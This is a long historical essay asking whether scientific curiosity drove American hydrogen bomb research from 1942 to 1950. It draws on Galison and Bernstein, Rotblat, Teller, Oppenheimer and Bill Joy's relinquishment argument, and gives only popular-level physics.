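# Scientific curiosity as a driver of dangerous technology, from the hydrogen bomb to AI

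## The argument that curiosity overrides caution

Scientific curiosity is the wish to know something for its own sake. It is usually harmless, but a familiar argument holds that it can override caution. In this view, scientists who want to find out whether a dangerous thing is possible will carry on until they have made it, even when they can see the danger. The usual example is the hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb sets off a much larger explosion in hydrogen. American scientists began to think about it in 1942. Although the United States had working atomic bombs from 1945, it went on to explode its first hydrogen device in 1952. Writers have since made similar arguments about genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI).

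### Three versions of the claim

The argument is hard to test in this loose form because it combines at least three claims. The strongest is that curiosity alone produces the technology. Scientists want the answer, and the weapon follows whether or not anyone else asked for it. A more modest claim is that curiosity keeps a few people working on an idea that has little funding, so the idea is still available when a sponsor (the government or company that pays for a technology and decides whether to build it) begins to want it. The third is that curiosity may weaken people's opposition to a technology, so that an interesting enough result leads them to work on what they had argued against.

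These claims need different evidence. Showing that curiosity was enough by itself would require a case in which scientists built something dangerous with no rival, customer or threat in view. Large weapons are unlikely to provide one, since physicists cannot pay for them. In January 1950 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that developing a single hydrogen bomb, just to learn whether it would work, would cost $100 million to $200 million. The claim about keeping an option alive requires only that scientists did work no sponsor had pressed for and that a sponsor later took it up. The claim about objectors requires evidence that people changed their minds, and that the change followed a technical discovery more closely than a war or a diplomatic failure.

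*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the American debate drawn largely from archives, concludes that the hydrogen bomb originated among scientists, and that one group of them kept the idea in front of political leaders for years. But Galison and Bernstein think President Harry Truman and his Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, then made the decision without being much influenced by the scientists on either side.

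### Curiosity and the motives close to it

People also use the word "curiosity" for motives that are not quite curiosity, though there was certainly real curiosity about fusion. Hydrogen nuclei had only ever fused in a self-sustaining reaction inside stars, and the prospect of making this happen on earth entranced many physicists, as Galison and Bernstein put it. Calculations might in principle satisfy that curiosity, as might a laboratory experiment if one could be found.

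Technical appeal is the attraction of an elegant solution to a hard problem. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described such solutions as "technically sweet". This appeal cannot explain why people start work on a dangerous technology, because there is no solution yet to admire. It might explain why people who had held back join the work late.

The wish to learn whether a device would work is another kind of curiosity, and probably a more dangerous one. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, told his colleagues in October 1945 that someone, someday, would have to know whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and that only building a thing finally settles its feasibility. He did not expect anyone to build this one in his time. If he was right, calculation might show that a particular design would fail, but only exploding a bomb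 could show that its design worked. A conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 likewise concluded that only a test of the complete bomb could give definite proof.

Edward Teller, the Hungarian-born physicist who was the hydrogen bomb's steadiest champion, defended it by arguing that scientists have a duty to explore. A person can hold this moral belief while finding the subject dull. But someone who is really driven by fascination with the subject could also cite duty because it sounds respectable, so the argument is hard to use as evidence of motive.

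### The technological imperative

The duty to explore broadens into the technological imperative, the belief that people must, or will, discover or build whatever they can. Galison and Bernstein find three forms of this belief among the advocates of the hydrogen bomb.

The abstract form of the argument appeals to the nature of science. Teller argued that scientists will pursue a line of inquiry whatever anyone feels about it. He believed that someone with a grateful government behind them would try to reproduce the energy of the sun, so he considered any attempt to stop the research both futile and immoral.

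The political form of the argument holds that American physicists owed their fellow citizens whatever nuclear weapons they could develop, and that the elected government would be responsible for how it used them. Bradbury compared physicists to doctors, who study cancer without wanting anyone to catch it. He argued that physicists likewise had to find out how terrible the release of nuclear energy could be, and that a demonstration would warn the world better than any manifesto.

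The competitive form of the argument does not depend on a theory of science. If the bomb was feasible, the argument goes, either the United States or the Soviet Union would build it, so American scientists had to make sure their country built it first.

Galison and Bernstein observe that advocates who said the hydrogen bomb "had to be built" meant this as both an order and a forecast. The two are easy to confuse, which makes the argument much more persuasive. Even if somebody was bound to build the bomb, it would not follow that any particular physicist ought to help. The three forms of the argument also depend on curiosity to very different degrees. In the abstract form, inquiry itself drives events. The competitive form would apply even to a physicist with no interest in fusion. Unlike the abstract form, it would lose its force if the two governments reached a reliable agreement.

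Many scientists rejected this argument at the time. Albert Einstein and the physicist Victor Weisskopf objected to its passivity. Einstein argued that scientists carry a particularly heavy responsibility for weapons of mass destruction because such weapons depend on their work. Not everyone who had built the atomic bomb felt the imperative, either. In September 1945 a panel of four of them, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, advised the government not to develop the hydrogen bomb, though they knew the work would involve a good deal of new basic physics.

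### Bill Joy's essay

The best-known general statement of the worry came half a century later, in Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000. Joy was a computer scientist who had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was then its chief scientist. He wrote about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules), and he saw the atomic scientists' experience as a warning of how a process can take on a life of its own.

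Joy's argument rests on a difference between these technologies and nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon needs large facilities and rare materials, so governments could keep some control by guarding those. For the newer technologies, Joy wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them" (quoted in Reason, an American magazine critical of him). Their products might also copy themselves, so one accident or crime could spread without further human help. If guarding the materials no longer works, only the knowledge can be guarded, so Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale, along with strict codes of ethics for scientists. According to a news report carried by IATP, an American institute for agriculture and trade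 policy, he cited as a precedent the US government's decision to abandon its development of biological weapons.

Most computer industry leaders politely dismissed the proposal as hysterical pessimism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that these developments are inevitable, so the sensible course is ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The futurist Max More called relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) and complained that Joy had ignored people who had thought about the matter for years.

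Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, objected to Joy's argument on nearly the opposite grounds from Kurzweil. They accused him of technological determinism, the belief that technology alone determines what happens to society, and cited failed forecasts. In 1940 a Caltech physicist promised household power from uranium. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but the country had about 100 by then. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years regulators, protesters and shoppers in several countries had held them back.

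Kurzweil's view is incompatible with Brown and Duguid's. If costs and public opposition can hold back a technology as well funded as nuclear power, "inevitable" is too strong a word. Brown and Duguid's examples are evidence against the claim that curiosity is enough by itself, since in each case scientists knew how to do far more than anyone did. The examples are weaker evidence against Joy's fear, because they concern how widely people adopt a technology, and Joy feared technologies that could be dangerous with only one adopter. Some of Brown and Duguid's reassurance has also dated badly, since they expected machines to lack common sense and human-level conversation for a long time.

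Joy seems to have changed his position later. In *How much do we need to know?*, Huang's interview with him some years after the essay, Joy argues for limiting access to dangerous information and technologies, a milder demand than limiting what anyone may try to find out. By then his venture-capital firm had also announced $200 million for defences against biological attack and pandemics.

### The bomb and its physics

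Joy was writing about things that mostly did not exist yet. The people who made the hydrogen bomb left a large record, though following it takes a little physics.

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and a few more neutrons that go on to split other nuclei. In a bomb, this chain reaction grows explosively within a tiny fraction of a second. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in this case those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. These nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they join only when they collide at enormous speed, at temperatures of hundreds of millions of degrees. A hydrogen bomb contains an atomic bomb because, in the 1940s,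 nothing else people could make seemed able to produce such heat on a useful scale.

The pre-1951 design for the hydrogen bomb was called the Super. It relied on heat from an atomic bomb to ignite the fuel, and calculations eventually showed that it would probably fail. Its replacement, radiation implosion, uses X-rays from the atomic bomb to compress the fuel.

An atomic bomb has a practical limit on its size because too much uranium or plutonium in one place starts a chain reaction on its own, which the designer has to prevent until the moment of firing. Deuterium, the fuel of a hydrogen bomb, does not react in any quantity until something heats it, so a designer who wants a bigger explosion can add more. Physicists understood this from the beginning. Deuterium also cost only cents per gram, while the material for an atomic bomb cost hundreds of dollars per gram. In May 1945 Oppenheimer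 estimated that a hydrogen bomb might equal 10 million to 100 million tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb equalled about 15,000 tons. But Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech, pointed out in 1949 that the area a bomb destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys 100 times the area.

The American work took about ten years:

- **1942:** Fermi and Teller discuss a hydrogen bomb over lunch. That summer a conference under Oppenheimer at Berkeley concludes that one is possible.
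- **September 1945:** A month after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the panel of four physicists advises against developing it.
- **August to October 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. Two months later the General Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists under Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposes the Super.
- **31 January 1950:** Truman announces that work on the hydrogen bomb will continue.
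- **March 1951:** Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam propose radiation implosion.
- **1 November 1952:** The United States explodes the first full-scale hydrogen device, at Eniwetok in the Pacific.

### Why the hydrogen bomb is a fair test, though not a clean one

The atomic bomb is weak evidence that curiosity overrides caution. Its makers believed they were racing Nazi Germany, and almost none of them questioned the project before Germany's defeat. Fear is enough to explain their work, however curious they were.

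The hydrogen bomb needs more explanation because the United States already had a weapon that could destroy a city. Galison and Bernstein find no strong industrial interest behind the new bomb and little lobbying from the armed forces before Truman's decision. As of 1948, the military had not said it wanted one. Many of the scientists also saw the moral problem in advance and argued about it, so caution and curiosity can be observed in the same people.

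The Soviet test of August 1949 complicates the argument. Before it, the hydrogen bomb was a minor research topic. Afterward, senators, officials and physicists warned that the Soviet Union might get there first, so both fear and curiosity were reasons to pursue the bomb. The years before the test are better evidence of curiosity's influence, but fear was present then too, first because of the war with Germany and later because of the Cold War. Those years also show how little curiosity could achieve without a sponsor who considered the work urgent. Teller recalled that between 1947 and 1949 only three senior physicists had worked on the Super, for eight months, two months and one month, with two or three helpers doing calculations for a year. That effort was enough to keep the idea alive but far too little to produce a bomb.

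### What the participants wrote down, and when

The surviving evidence includes committee minutes, letters, diaries, sworn testimony, memoirs and interviews from decades later. Much of the testimony comes from the 1954 hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, which the Atomic Energy Commission held partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Galison and Bernstein think historians have relied too heavily on that transcript. Most of the leading scientists had changed sides at least once, but the transcript gives the impression of two fixed camps, for and against the bomb.

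Participants' recollections also changed. The physicist Luis Alvarez, testifying against Oppenheimer in 1954, said that Oppenheimer had been lukewarm about the hydrogen bomb before October 1949, but in 1988 he told Galison that he had expected Oppenheimer to support it strongly. Published diaries also need to be read with care. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, noted in October 1949 that James Conant, the president of Harvard, opposed the Super "on moral grounds", but cut those words from the version he published.

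Some accounts suited the people who gave them. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, described the 1951 idea as an unpredictable inspiration of Teller's, which meant that nobody was to blame for the delay. Teller described it as a natural outgrowth of earlier work. His description was less modest than it sounds, because it implied that a more energetic laboratory would have found the idea years sooner, and he had long complained about the laboratory's lack of energy. Those who lived longest also had the most chances to tell the story. When Galison began filming participants in 1988, Oppenheimer was dead and Teller was a forceful interviewee, so Galison used Oppenheimer's papers to fill out his side, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Early Days of the H-bomb*.

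Official papers are also a poor place to look for curiosity. Scientists who want a government to fund a weapon write about security and leave out that the physics is thrilling. The panel's report of September 1945 listed the basic research a hydrogen bomb would require but did not mention the fascination that Galison and Bernstein describe. The absence of curiosity from the minutes therefore proves little. When scientists do express a wish to know, it can be hard to interpret. In June 1948, when Conant was uneasy about a step towards the Super, Fermi answered that it was unwise "to remain in ignorance of the possibilities". It is unclear from the minutes whether he was speaking as a physicist who wanted to know or as an adviser who thought ignorance was dangerous while the Soviet Union was at work.

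## Hydrogen bomb research at Los Alamos, 1942–1946

The hydrogen bomb began when Fermi, walking back to Columbia University after lunch with Teller, wondered aloud whether an atomic bomb might heat deuterium enough to make it fuse. Galison and Bernstein date the lunch to early 1942. Chadwick and Reed (2024), in *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion*, prefer September or October 1941, the date in Teller's memoirs, and reproduce a 1942 letter in which Compton traced Fermi's first discussions of the subject to 1939. The idea was highly speculative on any of these dates. In the autumn of 1941 American physicists had only microscopic amounts of the materials for an atomic bomb, and their first chain reaction was more than a year away. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone had asked Fermi for a bigger bomb.

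### The Berkeley conference

Teller at first doubted Fermi's idea because his own calculations seemed to show that an atomic bomb could not ignite deuterium. Early in 1942 he joined the wartime laboratory in Chicago, where he and the physicist Emil Konopinski had no assignment for a few days, so he suggested that they finish disproving the idea. Teller later said that they failed because the obstacles were lower than he had thought. By July, on their way to a conference in California, the two men believed they knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. The episode is an unusually clear example of curiosity driving research, though it rests on Teller's own account.

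Oppenheimer had called the Berkeley conference to work on the theory of the atomic bomb, which looked easy. In May he had written to Lawrence that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Robert Serber, one of Oppenheimer's former students, seemed to have already worked out the essentials with two colleagues. Bethe later testified that the physicists expected an atomic bomb to be so simple to assemble that they could put their main effort into fusion. Teller presented his calculations about two days in, and fusion became the main topic. Serber remembered the conference as fun. He recalled that Teller arrived every morning with a bright idea and Bethe proved it wrong overnight.

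Teller's first rough equations suggested that the bomb might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust. More realistic calculations that summer indicated that it would not. Nobody could responsibly have settled the question by experiment, so doing more theoretical physics was both the cautious course and the way to satisfy curiosity.

Bethe, who later said he had never believed in the scheme, also found that the fuel would lose too much energy to radiation. At the temperatures fusion needs, fast electrons in the fuel give up energy to the surrounding radiation, which carries it away. This loss, called the inverse Compton effect, grows quickly as the fuel gets hotter. Deuterium alone would have to reach more than 400 million degrees, and the exploding atomic bomb would destroy the device before fusion could start. Konopinski suggested adding tritium, which fuses with deuterium at a lower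 temperature and releases about five times as much energy. As Chadwick and Reed explain, he knew of a neglected 1938 experiment in which Arthur Ruhlig, at the University of Michigan, had seen signs that the two react very readily, though Teller later called the suggestion an inspired guess. But tritium is extremely rare in nature, and making it is slow and expensive.

Oppenheimer was as excited as anyone. On 25 July 1942 he wrote to the physicist John Manley about an experiment they had to do to measure how readily tritium reacts with deuterium and lithium. "It is a lulu!" he wrote, and asked Manley to treat the subject as "secret squared". His optimistic summary of the conference caused a stir in Washington and Chicago, and in September Compton was writing to Conant about "Oppenheimer's new result". A sponsor therefore knew of the hydrogen bomb within months of the first serious calculations.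 The conference still recommended an atomic bomb for the war.

### Teller's group during the war

When Los Alamos opened in 1943, Oppenheimer allowed some fusion research and approved a plant to liquefy deuterium. According to Teller, Oppenheimer also wanted a problem interesting enough to challenge the laboratory, because the first design for a plutonium bomb seemed certain to work. That design did not work, and the laboratory had to start again with a harder one. Teller also had a military argument for fusion research, because in the autumn of 1943 he feared that the Germans were planning a deuterium bomb.

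In September 1943 the laboratory's Governing Board said that no more than one person should work full time on the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. Teller's group was interested enough to spend perhaps half its time on it that winter anyway, although its assigned job was the mathematics of implosion, in which explosives squeeze plutonium until it detonates. In February 1944 Teller told the board that his original calculations had been too optimistic because he had overlooked the inverse Compton effect. His group thought it hopeless to start the reaction in pure deuterium, and the board did not want to back a version with tritium. Richard Tolman, scientific adviser to General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the atomic bomb project, argued that Los Alamos still had a long-term obligation to the subject. The board let theoretical work continue as long as it did not interfere with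 the atomic bomb.

Teller's work on the hydrogen bomb interfered with the atomic bomb project. He declined to lead a group that would do the detailed implosion calculations, and in June 1944 Oppenheimer moved him and part of his team out of Bethe's division. They soon joined a new division under Fermi. Teller spent nearly the whole last year of the war on the hydrogen bomb, with Oppenheimer's and Bethe's approval, while most of those around him worked on the atomic bomb. His persistence mattered, but he could continue only because Oppenheimer was willing to spare him.

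The group could answer some of its questions without a bomb. Physicists at Purdue University in 1943, and later at Los Alamos, used particle accelerators and tiny samples to measure how readily tritium fuses with deuterium. The rate was roughly 100 times that for deuterium alone, according to Chadwick and Reed. But the Super depended on whether a burning region would spread through a large mass of fuel before everything flew apart, and these experiments could not show that.

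### The recommendations for peacetime

In 1944 Tolman chaired a government committee on what to do about atomic research after the war, and the leading Los Alamos physicists all advised it to support thermonuclear research. In September Oppenheimer urged that this work go ahead promptly and "with vigor and diligence". As a halfway step he suggested the booster, an atomic bomb with a little deuterium and tritium at its core, partly so that the research would not be purely theoretical. Teller reported in October that the Super would probably become feasible fairly soon after the first atomic bomb, and that about 100 scientists and technicians could do the work. Later that month Fermi recommended it as one of a few ways to make nuclear weapons much more powerful. Tolman's committee endorsed the work in December, warning that an enemy with such bombs might decide a war in the single day before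 declaring it.

Galison and Bernstein find no moral, scientific or strategic doubt about this research among the Los Alamos scientists during the war. In Washington, however, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, and Conant, his deputy, feared an arms race with the Soviet Union and hoped the prospect of a hydrogen bomb would persuade President Franklin Roosevelt to seek international control. They kept their fears from the scientists. In May 1945 Conant wanted both an all-out research programme on the weapon and an equally urgent push for an international armament commission. Galison and Bernstein attribute this combination to uncertainty and confusion.

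In June 1945 the Scientific Panel (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton) sent the Secretary of War a long list of proposals for nuclear research and suggested a budget of a billion dollars a year. Thermonuclear weapons were first on the list. The panel described fusion reactions both as one of the most important subjects to study and as a way to make atomic bombs a thousand or more times as powerful. It is unclear which reason mattered more to them, and they probably saw no need to choose, since the same work would serve both.

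### Why scientists stayed after Germany was out of the race

By the end of 1944, the original reason for building the atomic bomb had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their project. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in *Science*, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

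In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), Rotblat tried to explain why other scientists stayed. The laboratory's intelligence chief had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he relied on earlier conversations and much later ones. The reason he heard most often was "pure and simple scientific curiosity", a strong urge to find out whether the calculations and predictions would come true. These colleagues thought they should enter the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over, because they believed the bomb would save American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

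Rotblat's account supports the claim that curiosity led some scientists who had qualms about the work to put them off. It is often quoted as evidence that curiosity built the bomb, but he was describing only scientists with a social conscience, who he thought were a minority. He thought most of the others had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let someone else decide how to use it. Putting off qualms until after the test in July 1945 left little time to act on them, because Hiroshima was bombed three weeks later. Rotblat was also writing forty years afterward, about the atomic bomb rather than the hydrogen bomb, and he gave no numbers.

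Rotblat is also quoted as saying, more harshly, that the work "becomes an addiction" and that scientists find their justification afterwards. *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, quotes the remark without giving a source, so Rotblat's essay is better evidence.

In early July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard, who was trying to organise opposition to dropping the bomb on Japan, asked Teller for his support. Teller (1945) refused in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*. "I worked because the problems interested me," he wrote, adding that he would have felt it a great restraint not to go ahead. He thought a sense of duty might have kept him out of such work, but could not have made him do it against his inclinations. He was writing about the bomb project as a whole, but he had spent the past year on the problems of the hydrogen bomb.

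The letter deserves more weight than most statements of motive in this history, because Teller was answering a critic and a nobler reason would have served him better. It is also more trustworthy than his later accounts. *Martian perspectives* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear history, follows the historian Robert Crease in treating those accounts as the history Teller may have wished were true. Besides expressing curiosity, Teller argued in the letter that no agreement could outlaw a single weapon, and that using the bomb in combat might help convince people that the next war would be fatal.

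### The remarks attributed to Fermi and von Neumann

Fermi is supposed to have told worried colleagues, "Don't bother me with your conscientious scruples, the thing is superb physics!" The source for this famous remark is weak. *The Thing Is Superb Physics* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, traces it to a 1956 German book by the journalist Robert Jungk, who gave no citations. The English wording is from Jungk's translator. Fermi had died in 1954, so he could not comment. In Jungk's account, Fermi said it repeatedly in the weeks before the first atomic test, so it does not concern the hydrogen bomb.

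Lewis concluded that Fermi probably never made the remark. Physicists who had been at Los Alamos complained that Jungk's book was full of errors. Emilio Segrè, one of Fermi's closest friends, wrote that even people close to Fermi did not always know his views, which would be surprising if Fermi had kept repeating such a memorable opinion. Segrè did sometimes think Fermi believed that only the physics would last once the excitement had died down. The remark may therefore be a fair guess at Fermi's attitude, but it is not reliable evidence of what he said.

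The remark attributed to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped with the calculations for both bombs, is better sourced. One night early in 1945, he is said to have woken his wife, Klara, and told her that he and his colleagues were creating a monster. He reportedly added that it would be impossible not to see it through, and unethical for scientists not to do what they knew to be feasible, whatever the consequences. The source is Klara von Neumann's unfinished memoir. *Turing's Cathedral or women disappear* (Coyle, 2012) notes that the historian George Dyson drew heavily on the memoir in his book about early computing. Klara was a good witness because she was one of the first programmers of an electronic computer and could follow her husband's work. But she began the memoir only around 1962, according to Scientific American's *Lost Women of Science Podcast, Season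 2, Episode 5*, about seventeen years after the conversation and after her husband's death in 1957.

She may well have remembered the gist, but she is unlikely to have remembered a long speech word for word. It is also unclear which monster he meant, though by her account the computers frightened him more than the weapons did. If she remembered correctly, he was expressing a belief that scientists have a moral duty to build what they know is possible, which is different from curiosity.

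### The panel's refusal and Bradbury's talk

The bombing of Hiroshima changed the Scientific Panel's advice. In mid-August 1945 Oppenheimer told the Secretary of War that the technical prospects for the Super were quite favourable, but that the nation's safety could not rest on its scientific or technical prowess. In late September the panel advised against developing the weapon. Compton explained why in a letter of 27 September to Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce. He wrote that the panel's four members would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster that determined use of such a bomb would cause. He said the question could be reconsidered in ten years, when there might be an international government able to make the development safe or unnecessary.

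The same men had put thermonuclear weapons at the top of their list in June. They changed their minds while still confident in the physics, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim that scientific curiosity drives dangerous technology.

On 1 October, within days of the panel's report, Bradbury gave his talk about the need to learn someday whether a Super was feasible. He was as blunt as Compton about the danger. "We cannot avoid the responsibility of knowing the facts, no matter how terrifying," he said. He and the panel disagreed about whether to accept ignorance for the sake of safety. Bradbury held that only building a bomb could settle whether it was feasible, which meant that no one could get the answer without also making the weapon. The panel's position is consistent with that premise, since anyone who accepts it and does not want the bomb has to give up the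 answer. Bradbury still insisted on getting the answer, so his position required building a bomb, though he deferred this to "someday."

Bradbury also had to hold the laboratory together when most of the wartime staff wanted to return to universities and he had no clear mission to offer them. He said in the same talk that testing more bombs would give people some intellectual stimulus, and that another test like the first "might even be FUN". He later told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that the staff fell from about 4,000 to about 1,400 before it began to grow again. In an interview kept by the Nuclear Museum, he described setting a deadline in 1946 after which he would no longer pay anyone's way home, so that only people who believed in the place would stay. His talk appealed to curiosity partly to keep and recruit staff, as well as to express a physicist's desire for an answer.

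### Oppenheimer's speech of 2 November

Teller also rejected the panel's advice. He wrote to Fermi on 31 October that moral opposition to the hydrogen bomb was a fallacy, that the United States could build one in five years, and that other countries might get one at about the same time as their first atomic bombs. He thought that refusing to develop the bomb would only delay it, and that international control would be more stable if everyone knew the full extent of the problem.

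Two days later Oppenheimer, who had just resigned as director, spoke to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists about why they had made the atomic bomb. The laboratory reprinted the speech as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He said the fear that the enemy would get the bomb first had been strong at first but had worn off. Curiosity had motivated some people, "and rightly so", as had a sense of adventure. Some had argued that the world ought to know what was possible and deal with it, and some that the United States was the place where developing the bomb was least likely to end in disaster. Oppenheimer thought he had said all these things himself at one time or another.

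Oppenheimer said the real reason for the work was that it was "an organic necessity". "If you are a scientist," he said, "you cannot stop such a thing." In his view, a scientist believes that it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power to control it.

Taken literally, Oppenheimer's statement that building the atomic bomb was an "organic necessity" is the strongest claim about curiosity, and he was the person best placed to make it. But about five weeks earlier he had joined in advising the government not to develop the hydrogen bomb, and in the same speech he proposed an interim international agreement under which nobody would make bombs. He also said that the atomic bomb contained no revolutionary ideas, and that he did not feel any of them had learned very much, in a deep sense, from following it up. He was speaking to colleagues who had helped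 to destroy two cities, and defending science against people who wanted to control it as something dangerous. It was also comforting to believe that the work had been a necessity. Other scientists had refused to take part, including Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission and, as Scientific American recounts, turned down an invitation to join the project.

### The conference of April 1946

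Despite the panel's advice, Teller's small group carried on after the war and now worked only on fusion. Its main difficulty was the amount of calculation required, so von Neumann arranged for it to use the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, which the army had funded to calculate artillery tables. The hydrogen bomb became the machine's first full-scale problem. The calculations ran for about six weeks in December 1945 and January 1946 and used a million punched cards. They modelled how deuterium and tritium would behave from various starting temperatures, to test whether the reaction would sustain itself and ignite pure deuterium.

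The results were inconclusive because the machine could handle the problem in only one dimension, and the physicists had to leave out several effects to make it fit, including the inverse Compton loss that had looked so damaging in 1944. They dismissed much of the effort as training in using the computer. Teller took the results more seriously than some of his colleagues, and he and von Neumann pressed for a conference to review the bomb's prospects.

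In March 1946 Philip Morrison, a physicist at Los Alamos, wrote to Serber that the organisers wanted their colleagues' endorsement for a sizeable development programme. Morrison did not want to suppress the question of feasibility, and thought an answer might even be of general value. But he worried that work might begin because a group of physicists had found the design promising, when the President and the Secretary of State ought to decide. He begged Serber to come, against his "natural inclination", because otherwise nobody would put the objections strongly to "the enthusiasts". He also wanted critics there to test the physics, which he called ingenious but uncritical. He sent similar pleas to Oppenheimer and Bethe.

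Thirty-one people, including Serber but not Oppenheimer, Bethe or Fermi, met at Los Alamos from 18 to 20 April 1946 to discuss the Super. Most had already left the laboratory and returned only for the conference. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union, still worked there and also attended. The final report described the Super as likely to work and the design as workable on the whole, and stated that simple changes would fix any doubtful component. Anthony Turkevich, who had helped to run the ENIAC calculations, remembered the meeting as less hopeful. Serber found the draft conclusions incredible and went over them with Teller, who agreed to tone down the more extreme statements, but the finished report that Serber received a couple of months later included none of the changes.

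Both of Morrison's worries were therefore reasonable. Enthusiasm had influenced the technical verdict, and the sceptics with the most standing had stayed away. But the report also noted that the project would take a considerable fraction of the country's atomic resources, when the United States had only about nine atomic bombs, and that further decisions belonged to "the highest national policy". That was very close to what Morrison had asked for. The physicists did not start the programme on their own authority, and probably could not have, because the Super needed tritium in quantities that only the government's reactors could make.

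### A low priority

Teller had offered to stay at Los Alamos if Bradbury would set up a vigorous hydrogen bomb programme or, failing that, carry out a dozen atomic tests a year. Bradbury could do neither, and in 1946 Teller left for the University of Chicago. The few people who remained interested continued work on the Super at a low level. In *Igniting the Light Elements*, a history of the project based on laboratory archives, Fitzpatrick (1999) attributes the growth of the American nuclear weapons system to individuals who promoted it and explicitly rejects technological determinism. Hydrogen bomb research in these years fits that account, since without Teller there might have been no 1946 conference and little to show a sponsor later.

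Physics had little to do with the panel members' early changes of mind, since nobody had yet found a design that worked. Fermi was again urging work on the Super by February 1947, and Galison and Bernstein think the Cold War was probably the reason. Compton changed his mind in 1947 or 1948, when he feared the Soviet Union more and wanted the United States to have the weapon first.

Oppenheimer remained reluctant for longer. When Fermi made his case to the General Advisory Committee that February, Oppenheimer suggested it might be wiser not to push the Super at Los Alamos, because of "the prejudice against weapons among our colleagues". The others overruled him, and the Atomic Energy Commission decided to take the next steps, but slowly. In March Fermi told the committee that the work needed a theorist of Teller's ability who was also highly pessimistic about the bomb's chances. Oppenheimer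 proposed giving it a low priority, arguing that nobody could resolve the question within five years and that a full analysis might come at any time between 1952 and 1967. In late July 1949, a month before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, Lilienthal wrote that the theoretical studies were still going on at a pace that did not seriously interfere with the laboratory's more urgent work.

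## The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

In September 1949 an American plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. Physicists had said since the war that the Soviet Union would need about five years to build a bomb, but Manley, by then associate director of Los Alamos, admitted to his staff that the laboratory had been counting on having until 1952. Since early 1948, as the physicist Herbert York recounts in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), communists had already seized power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviets had blockaded West Berlin, and Mao's army had captured Peking.

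Within weeks several people proposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which became known as the crash programme. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission, included it in a list of 23 ways to improve nuclear weapons. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, called for "a quantum jump", with talent and money on the scale of the first atomic bomb if necessary.

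At Berkeley, Lawrence, Alvarez and the chemist Wendell Latimer independently reached the same conclusion. Galison and Bernstein note that Lawrence had paid little or no attention to the Super until that month, so fear of the Soviet Union explains his campaign better than any long fascination with fusion. On 10 October he and Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, the Joint Committee's chairman, that the Soviets might already be ahead, and that for the first time they feared America could lose a war. They had little evidence, but they pointed out that the Soviet physicist Kapitza was an authority on the light elements, and that a country unable to match the American stock of atomic bombs had every reason to go straight to the Super.

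Lilienthal, who disliked the idea, wrote in his diary that the two Berkeley men were "drooling over" the Super. Teller's letter to his Los Alamos colleagues on 13 October was more sober. He wanted the laboratory either to develop the bomb as soon as possible or to be able to say with reasonable confidence that it was not feasible. He was partly demanding an answer about feasibility, but most of the letter was about the Soviets. He warned that if they demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless".

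### The General Advisory Committee's weekend

The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin the crash programme. Oppenheimer opposed it at the committee's meeting, but a week earlier, on 21 October, he had written to Conant that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon" and that they had always known it had to be done. He doubted that "the miserable thing" would work, or that anything but an ox cart could deliver it. He was more worried that the country would come to see it as the way to keep the peace.

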